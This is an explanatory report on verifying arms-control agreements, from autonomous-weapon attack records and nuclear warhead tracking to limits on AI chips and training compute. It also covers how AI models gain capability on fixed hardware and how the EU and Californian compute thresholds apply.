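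A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision would be hard to verify by inspecting hardware. A remotely controlled drone and one that chooses its own targets can be the same aircraft, and converting one into the other might take only a software switch. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, writes that armed forces would find an inspection of the control software much too intrusive, and that such an inspection could not rule out a later update. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mountings. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give these up soon.

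Under the proposal, the owner records every attack. The control station stores the video that the operator saw, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also stores codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps read from physical keys required to operate the station. The state keeps this whole record. A sealed device, called a "glass box" because its design is public, calculates a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the command to attack.

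A second glass box on the weapon detects when it fires and stores that time with a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its hash and time to this box, which shows that the station and the weapon were in contact. The command must have come before the shot. If the clocks agree, and the weapon fired at 14:03:07 but the station recorded the command at 14:03:09, the operator cannot have ordered that shot.

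Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes regularly, either on visits or over a secure connection. They learn almost nothing about the attacks from the hashes. Months later, when the details no longer matter militarily, they can ask for the original record of a particular attack and check that it matches the hash they collected. They could choose attacks at random or pick ones that look suspicious. Altmann's examples of suspicious signs are a reaction too fast for a human and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could have controlled.

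The equipment would be fairly cheap, since armed forces already record attacks by remotely controlled weapons. But a matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the record since the attack, not that the record was true to begin with. A dishonest owner could write software that issues the command itself and adds a convincing video of an operator's hands. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult.

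A record could also be accurate even if there was very little human control. An operator who approved every target the computer suggested, spending one second on each, would still leave a perfect set of hashes. Gubrud and Altmann would not accept this as human control, because they want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. The videos would at least show inspectors how long the operator had to look.

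Random checks have a similar limit. If 2 per cent of a state's attacks were autonomous and inspectors examined 100 at random, they would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one autonomous attack. But the owner would take most care over the records of those attacks, or say that the enemy had destroyed the records. Inspectors would also need independent evidence of attacks by weapons that the owner had never registered, because those weapons would leave no hashes.

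Some drones in Ukraine can finish an attack after jamming cuts their contact with the operator, and such a drone could not receive the control station's hash. For weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann suggests sending their data to the control station beforehand. The data would show what happened up to that moment, but not whether the drone later switched targets.

The scheme also does little to prevent breakout. A state could keep honest records for ten years, then switch on an autonomous mode on the first day of a major war. Proof a year later would come too late. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is difficult to hide on a large scale. Their paper *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* argues that the prospect of later proof should be a sufficient deterrent if the treaty also provides for inspections. This seems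 plausible for a state in a limited war that cares about its reputation, but less so for one that thinks it is about to be defeated. Better simulators would also weaken the argument about testing.

Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to develop and test the glass boxes and systematically study how a state might cheat. The political obstacle is larger. More than 100 states had called for a binding agreement by 2024, but ten opposed one, and the UN forum where states were discussing it decides by consensus.

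### What inspection gives away

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme around secrecy because an inspector who learns enough about a weapon to be reassured may also learn how to defeat it. A rival with a radar's code could check whether the radar violated a treaty, but could also see how to jam it. CNAS cites this problem as one reason states hesitate to accept monitoring.

How serious the problem is depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, from firearms and railcars to drones and spacecraft. They asked how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need a closer look, which reveals many secrets unrelated to the treaty if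 the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

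Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table a "dead zone", because states there need intrusive inspections but have the most to lose by allowing them. Nuclear technology is also hard to classify from outside, since a plant that enriches uranium can supply a reactor or a bomb. But inspectors in such a plant see little of the rest of the country's industry, so governments have been more willing to let them in.

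The pattern across the 24 technologies is suggestive, but it can't show how much the technology mattered compared with politics, because Vaynman and Volpe set other causes aside to isolate the effect of technology. They also excluded components and means of production, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. When Vaynman and Volpe rated these two, both fell in the dead zone, but they warned against counting this as support for their theory because states had seen little to gain from limiting such things.

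Software in general would probably fall in the dead zone too. Vaynman and Volpe consider, among other things, how quickly an owner can convert a technology from civilian to military use, and a new program may take minutes to load. The same operating system or navigation code may also run in many weapons, so an inspector who studied it in one weapon could find a flaw that affected them all.

### Better monitoring can reveal more

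Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that for limits on AI, better monitoring could increase the risk of exposing secrets, even though sensors and automated analysis can replace some visits. AI that is better at spotting a violation in monitoring data will also be better at extracting secrets from it. Even a series of bare confirmations that a laboratory was within its limits might reveal how often it ran experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. The rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better systems.

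Daley describes a possible feedback loop in which a government that fears such analysis provides less data, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more fearful. Daley uses the test ban negotiations of early 1963 to show how political the acceptable amount of doubt can be. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

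Daley's argument is good, but it offers no measurements of how much an analyst could learn from monitoring data. The effect might also be smaller than Daley fears. A rival with powerful AI will analyse satellite images and job advertisements with or without a treaty, so the treaty's data may add less as analysis of other sources improves. The important quantity is the extra information that monitoring provides, which the parties could try to measure before they agree.

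Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that an inspected state should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley mentions recent research that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that this could work for a whole agreement against a determined state.

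### Proving limited facts about warheads

Cryptographic commitments are one way for a state to provide evidence without revealing a secret. The state hands over the hash of a statement and may later reveal the statement itself. The other side cannot read the statement from the hash, but if the state changes the statement, it will no longer match the hash.

Short statements need extra protection. If a statement contains only a date, one of 50 bases and one of ten status codes, there are 365 × 50 × 10 = 182,500 possible statements for a given year. An ordinary computer could hash them all in about a second and see which one matches the state's hash. The state therefore adds a long random number to the statement before hashing it, and reveals that number only when it reveals the statement.

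In December 2022, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed American officials and other experts how commitments could help track nuclear warheads. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) describes the demonstration, which the State Department paid for. The team used 50 imaginary warheads, 25 American and 25 Russian, each with a "passport" listing its movements, maintenance and changes of status. The passport of one Russian cruise missile warhead had 27 entries over about five years. The owner would start by committing to the passports of all its declared warheads. This would reveal their number but not their locations. The owner would then commit to each new entry.

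The other side could then challenge specific entries. Suppose an old satellite photograph shows a warhead convoy arriving at a base on a particular day. The challenger asks the owner to reveal the entry for that arrival and checks that it matches the hash received earlier. The challenger does not have to explain why it is asking, so the owner cannot be sure which entries the challenger can check independently. Challenging a random entry would be less useful, because without outside knowledge the challenger could not tell a true entry from a false one.

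*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that chains together the entries for each warhead, so the owner cannot rewrite an earlier entry without detection. The system also combines American and Russian hash functions and stays secure as long as one of them does, so neither government has to trust the other's function.

The team also used zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data follow a rule without revealing the data. For example, the owner might prove that a warhead has not moved to a place the treaty forbids, without saying where it is. In the demonstration, the team tested several dozen such rules on the 50 passports. Such a proof is very strong evidence that the entries obey the rules, but it cannot show that the entries are true, because it works just as well if an officer enters the wrong base.

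Perry and Zhukov therefore rely on the databases that the American and Russian armed forces already keep. Both countries have good reason to keep these accurate, because a false entry could lead them to lose track of a nuclear weapon. However, the system covers only declared warheads. Perry and Zhukov argue that a secret inventory would be hard to run alongside the official one, but accept that other measures would have to deal with that possibility. Inspectors would still have to visit sites, though perhaps less often.

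A state could in principle use the same methods for a weapon's software. It could commit to every version of a missile's guidance program and reveal each one years later, when it was obsolete, so the other side could judge whether past declarations had been honest. It might also prove that a secret program had passed an agreed test without revealing the program. Such a proof would be only as good as the test, and software can be written to pass a test, as Volkswagen's was. Inspectors would also need evidence that the missiles were running that program.

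## How AI models gain capability on the same hardware

An AI model is also software, and its developer can improve it without adding a chip. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is mostly a large file of weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The developer can train a new model with better methods or data, train an existing one further, or have it learn from a stronger model's answers. The developer can also keep the weights unchanged and let the model compute longer before it answers, give it better tools, or run many copies as a team.

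All of these use computation, which the chips supply. In pretraining, usually the longest stage, the model processes huge amounts of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb:

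training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with 170 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips finish the run in about 29 days. (The numbers are invented but realistic.)

### Better training methods and data

A developer can redesign the model so that it uses only some of its weights for each token, or remove repetitive and low-quality text from the training data. Much of this work is undramatic. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of working out how much code to include in the training text.

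Pretraining a new model is the slowest way to gain capability, because the developer has to experiment on small models and then complete a full pretraining run. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Once the run is over, copying the new weights to every server is quick.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Effective compute combines the two:

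effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations achieves after one year what would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ in the base year, and after two years what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁶. A developer who only wants to match the base-year model can do so two years later with a thirty-sixth of the computation. The 10,000 chips in the example would need 19 hours instead of 29 days, or about 280 chips could do it in 29 days.

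To reach this estimate, Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single capability scale based on their scores on 38 tests. They then looked at three families of Llama models, made by Meta. The models in each family differ in size but share the same methods, so comparing them shows how much capability increases with extra computation. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods.

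The estimated gains differ widely among the three Llama families, at about four, five and twenty times a year. Statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50 times a year. After two years, the run of 10²⁵ operations would still be equivalent to 10²⁵ at the low end, but to 2.5 × 10²⁸ at the high end. Sixfold is a reasonable central figure, but it is too uncertain for a negotiator to rely on.

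Other estimates are no more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates efficiency gains of two to six times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from 3 to 60, and notes that a legal threshold set in training compute would have to fall as efficiency rises. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year.

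### Whether small developers gain as much

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the benefit of better methods varies with the scale of training. The sixfold figure assumes an equal benefit at every scale, which would mean that a laboratory with a few hundred chips gains as much in proportion as one with a hundred thousand.

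An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed to do equally well. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Even with others from published research, the total was below a hundredfold.

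The transformer replaced the LSTM, which was the standard design before 2017. In experiments comparing the two at a range of sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy level of prediction and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage grew with scale, and if that trend continued up to the training runs of 2023, the switch to transformers alone reduced the computation needed about 350-fold.

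That is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights. It also depends on how well the researchers tuned the older design. Still, it explains why small experiments find so much less progress than studies of leading models, and it implies that developers with the most chips have gained the most from better methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the idea with an invented case in which one improvement saves 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times more efficient.

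Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and concluded that training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, but that better methods mattered most for smaller models. Among large developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years.

Both findings can be right. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text after pretraining, with methods known by 2023. A test score also reflects everything that happens to the model afterwards, including what it learned from stronger models. Small developers may therefore gain less from better pretraining and more from copying stronger models. Secrecy could also hold them back, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that they will eventually catch up as long as the industry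 shares some of its progress.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Most estimates of efficiency come from outsiders who have to guess how much computation a company used. In November 2026, OpenAI released unusually direct evidence about its own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 (2022).

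Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60 per cent the loss would be 0.51. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

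METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plotted these losses against release dates. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 17 per cent a year after it.

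The second line covers less than a year, so a few models determine its slope. The earlier, flatter line may also be misleading. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the early progress would look slower than it was. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though the blog's author doubts it.

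Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look more capable than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. The choice of text made little difference to the results, which weakens the objection, though it could still apply to OpenAI's models.

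Raschka points out that the record shows dates but not training compute, which is its biggest gap for a treaty on chips. A lower loss could come from better methods, a bigger run or both. The commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time to much larger runs. If so, the break is partly a delayed increase in computation. But according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic, a rival developer, says that most of the models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, so large gains do not necessarily require record-breaking runs.

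The break is also missing from two broader indices of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output. The record is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but much weaker evidence of how far it would have improved with a fixed number of chips.

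### Post-training

After pretraining, the developer trains the model further to make it useful. Much of this training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

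The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a similar example with GPT-4o and o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149.

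Post-training can take much less compute than pretraining. Suppose the model with 170 billion weights makes 50 attempts at each of a million problems, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so this needs about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7 per cent of the original run. On the same 10,000 chips it would take two days if the chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining, which they usually don't. Developers repeat the process many times, so post-training can use a much larger share of the compute that pretraining did, but starting from an existing model still saves them months.

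Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without better pretraining. He scored 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built with the method of Ho and colleagues. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the improvement occurred at a fixed pretraining loss, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent.

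That half includes everything that changed after pretraining, such as longer reasoning and learning from stronger models, so it overstates the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Ivanov also doubts how well the result applies to the leading companies. If they could no longer improve their pretraining, they would presumably put more effort into post-training than the makers of these 19 models did.

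The effect may be large at the frontier. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. One possible explanation is that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing model into a superhuman AI researcher. This is their judgement, and no measurement has settled it yet.

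### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger model, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's worked solutions, so it doesn't have to find out how to solve a problem by trial and error.

Suppose a teacher model with a trillion weights writes a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each, which takes about 2 × 10²² operations. Training an existing student model with 30 billion weights on these solutions takes only 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, which 100 chips could do in about 13 hours. Together, the two steps use about 0.2 per cent as many operations as the 10²⁵-operation run.

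More than 90 per cent of that computation happens on the teacher's chips, which may belong to another company in another country. An inspector who counted only the student's chips would miss most of what produced the improvement. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate for a similar reason, because the computation in a model's final training run does not reflect the teacher's contribution.

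Distillation probably accounts for part of the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues measured. They list teacher models, better data and better engineering among the techniques that can make a developer more efficient, but did not measure each one separately. They also found that some developers got up to 61 times more out of their computation than small developers did.

In distillation, a student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do, so the technique spreads capability faster than it creates it. That may still be enough to undermine a limit on chips, because a state that could never train a frontier model on its own hardware might get close to one by querying someone else's enough times and training on the answers.

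### More computation for each answer

A developer can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or try the problem several times and keep the best answer. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 in a Thinking and a Pro version, and Pro used more computation and answered more slowly but was more likely to be right.

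If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

Making 20 attempts at each question takes 20 times as much computation as making one. The method also works only if something can pick out the right answer, such as a program that checks a proof or runs the code. Attempts by one model are not fully independent, so the same misreading of a problem may recur in all 20.

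Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the change from ordinary to reasoning models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Some of that gain came from reinforcement learning, since a model has to learn to use the extra reasoning time well. Reasoning models also need considerably more compute to produce each answer.

Once a model can reason at length, its owner can let it reason for longer by changing a setting, which takes minutes. An inspector who compared hashes of the weights from before and after the change would find no difference, much as Volkswagen's engine program stayed the same while its settings varied. But on a fixed stock of chips, using 20 times as much computation for each question means answering a twentieth as many.

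### Tools and teams of agents

According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. The harness is the ordinary software around a model, which may let it search the web, run programs, keep notes and check its work. The harness may also split a long task among several copies of the model, called agents or subagents, with one copy in charge.

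A few programmers can write a new harness and release it within days, without a training run. The harness uses more inference compute, roughly in proportion to the number of agents and how long they work. As with longer reasoning, the weights and their hash stay the same.

How much tools add is hard to measure because test scores usually mix their effect with others. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, offers indirect evidence. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This pattern would fit if much of the acceleration depended on tools and repeated attempts. Epoch AI suggests another possible reason, that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

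The evidence on teams of agents is more anecdotal. Willison (2026) quotes a reviewer who found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could manage many subagents well on long tasks. But two hours into building a video game level, it stopped to ask the reviewer which of two obscure file names a subagent should use. Better coordination software could fix faults like that without changing the model.

### What a fixed stock of chips limits

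A stock of chips limits how many operations a developer can perform. The 10,000 chips in the example can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ useful operations in a year, whatever program they run. Their memory also limits the size of the model they can hold.

Nobody can calculate the greatest capability that a given number of operations could produce, because nobody knows the best possible way to train a model. Pretraining loss must have a floor, since some text is unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that floor at 1.9 for the text in their experiments, but the floor for leading models is unknown. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty. Even a model that had reached the floor could still improve through post-training and better tools.

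Limiting chips restricts the number of AI agents that can run at once more effectively than it restricts the quality of each agent's work. At two operations per weight for each token, the 10,000 chips can produce at most about 12 million tokens a second from the model with 170 billion weights. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second, that is enough for roughly 118,000 agents at once. A better model could make each agent more useful, just as better guidance made each missile more likely to destroy its silo, but 80 single-warhead missiles could never destroy more than 80 silos. The limit on agents is less fixed, because developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from fewer operations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that inference efficiency has recently been improving about as fast as training efficiency.

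Freezing the number of chips would slow the growth of effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* gets growth of about 11 times a year by multiplying three factors: 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending on hardware and 3 from better algorithms. With the hardware frozen, only the gain from algorithms would remain. After three years, effective compute would be 27 times its starting level instead of about 1,400 times.

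Even the factor of 3 may be too high if hardware is frozen. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company's 2026 model uses three times as much computation as its 2025 model. Matching it with the 2025 methods would have taken ten times as much computation as the 2025 model used, so the new methods seem about three times as efficient. But if the company tried them at the 2025 scale, it might find a gain of only 2.5 times, because some of the improvements work best in large runs. Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow little in that time. Gundlach and colleagues expect a larger effect, since researchers may not discover such improvements without large runs to test them on.

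The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI now does some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) asks whether this could keep progress accelerating with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, for that to happen, AI has to take over more kinds of research task and also get more research out of each chip. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

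It is less clear whether progress in efficiency would keep accelerating. For that to happen, each doubling of total research effort has to produce more than one doubling of efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations. The model leaves out any shortage of computation for training runs and experiments, so a freeze on chips would probably restrain progress more than these results suggest. However, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, came to think a lasting acceleration was moderately more likely after METR reported how much AI was already speeding up AI research.

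Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The leading companies could measure that rate far better than outsiders, because they know how much computation each of their models used.

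## Limiting AI by counting chips and computation

Most proposals for a treaty on advanced AI begin with chips. They treat chips as the nuclear treaties treated missile launchers, as expensive objects that a state cannot do without and that a rival may be able to count. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the time they leave the factory.

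Chips are still harder to count than launchers. New START allowed each side 800 launchers, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Chips are also easier to move than missile silos, because a person can carry one. And while a launcher has essentially one purpose, the same chip can be used to train a forbidden model or run a harmless chatbot. Inspectors therefore have to find the chips and then establish what they are being used for.

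### From declared chips to unexplained computation

A state would start by declaring its chips, their owners and their locations. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the serial numbers. If a site declared 10,000 chips but had secretly moved 500, an inspector who looked for 60 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one missing. Cameras and guarded exits could keep chips in place between visits. The first declaration would be the hardest to check, because millions of chips have already been sold and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them.

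Chips could also help prove their location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. If the owner delays the reply, the chip only seems farther away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and installs it in another computer.

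Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden data centres. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts often use as a unit of measure, draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide can draw more than 10 megawatts, and most data centres contain no AI chips, so a satellite would have trouble picking out the right buildings.

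Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to tell training from ordinary use, even though both consist of the same arithmetic. Power consumption can help distinguish them. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed in training and 20 per cent when answering users. But a state could slow its training to 20 per cent, though the run would take twice as long. To make this harder, inspectors could briefly read the code, record the pattern of power use and network traffic that an approved job produces, and then check only that the pattern stays the same.

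Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. The operator would divide the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. A pod can answer questions on its own, since little more than text has to go in and out. To train one large model together, the pods would have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. One full update for the previous section's model, which has 170 billion weights, is about 340 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it over a link of 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text, would take more than nine hours, and a training run needs many thousands of updates.

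Inspectors could check these links by looking at cables and network equipment, without reading any code. A slow link would count as what SALT II called a functionally related observable difference, because it is visible and hinders the forbidden work. It also hinders some permitted work, such as generating video. Developers are learning to train models across distant sites with fewer data exchanges, which could make the limit useless.

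The last step is compute accounting. Inspectors work out how many operations the chips could have performed, subtract the work they have verified, and compare the remainder with the threshold:

chips × speed × time − verified operations < threshold

The 10,000 chips in the earlier example can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ useful operations in a year. If the treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, inspectors must account for at least 92 per cent of that capacity to rule out a forbidden run at the site.

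To verify a declared training run, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen stretches of it in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether they get the same weights. Even accurate records leave room to hide other computation, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may take 1.5 × 10²⁵, so someone could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations for something else.

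Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each mechanism was in November 2024 and how long it would take to develop:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between pods | High | Under 1 year |
| Power and network patterns, with brief access to code | High | Under 2 years |
| Timed replies from chips | High | 2–4 years |
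| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip that monitors or restricts it | Medium | 2–5 years |

These times assume that governments badly want the mechanisms and pay for them. Most of the simpler methods need more access to the site, so a government in a hurry would have to let inspectors see more.

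### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the mechanisms into six layers, each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement. Every layer has to show that declared work happened as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that declared sites did nothing else, and that there are no large undeclared sites. A cheat will exploit whichever of these the inspectors check worst, so more cameras at declared sites do little good if nobody is looking for undeclared sites.

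Three of the layers are technical. One uses security features inside the chips, another devices that tap the data passing between chips, and the third sensors that measure power and similar signals, together with repeated calculations. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect a determined state could get around all three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Features inside the chips would reveal the most, but if existing chips turn out to be insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers could fit some taps and sensors to chips already in use.

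The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start on these soon because they need no new technology and have long precedent. How well they would work is unclear. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. If AI did most of the work and only 30 people knew, the chance would be 26 per cent, and a government would choose those 30 for their loyalty.

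### Thresholds in European and Californian law

Two laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, though neither forbids training above its threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as systemic risks, and change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

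California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish how it manages catastrophic risks.

The laws differ on how they treat later changes to a model. The EU counts the computation used before release, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The round of reinforcement learning in the previous section's example took 7 × 10²³, so another company could carry out four such rounds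 without reaching the threshold.

SB 53 counts the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original training run, so a developer can't stay under 10²⁶ operations by training in stages. It also requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model above the threshold. Like the CFE Treaty's main definitions, it doesn't define how much change makes a new version. Under either law, a model's total doesn't rise when its developer gives the finished model better tools or more time to reason.

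Anthropic's disclosure about its own models shows how quickly a compute threshold can stop covering advanced models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, reports that most of the company's 2026 models took at most 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, and many took considerably less. If Anthropic counts the way California does, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, although some of them advanced the state of the art. A reply in the thread notes that the company's largest models may well have used more, and one such model is enough to bring the company under the law.

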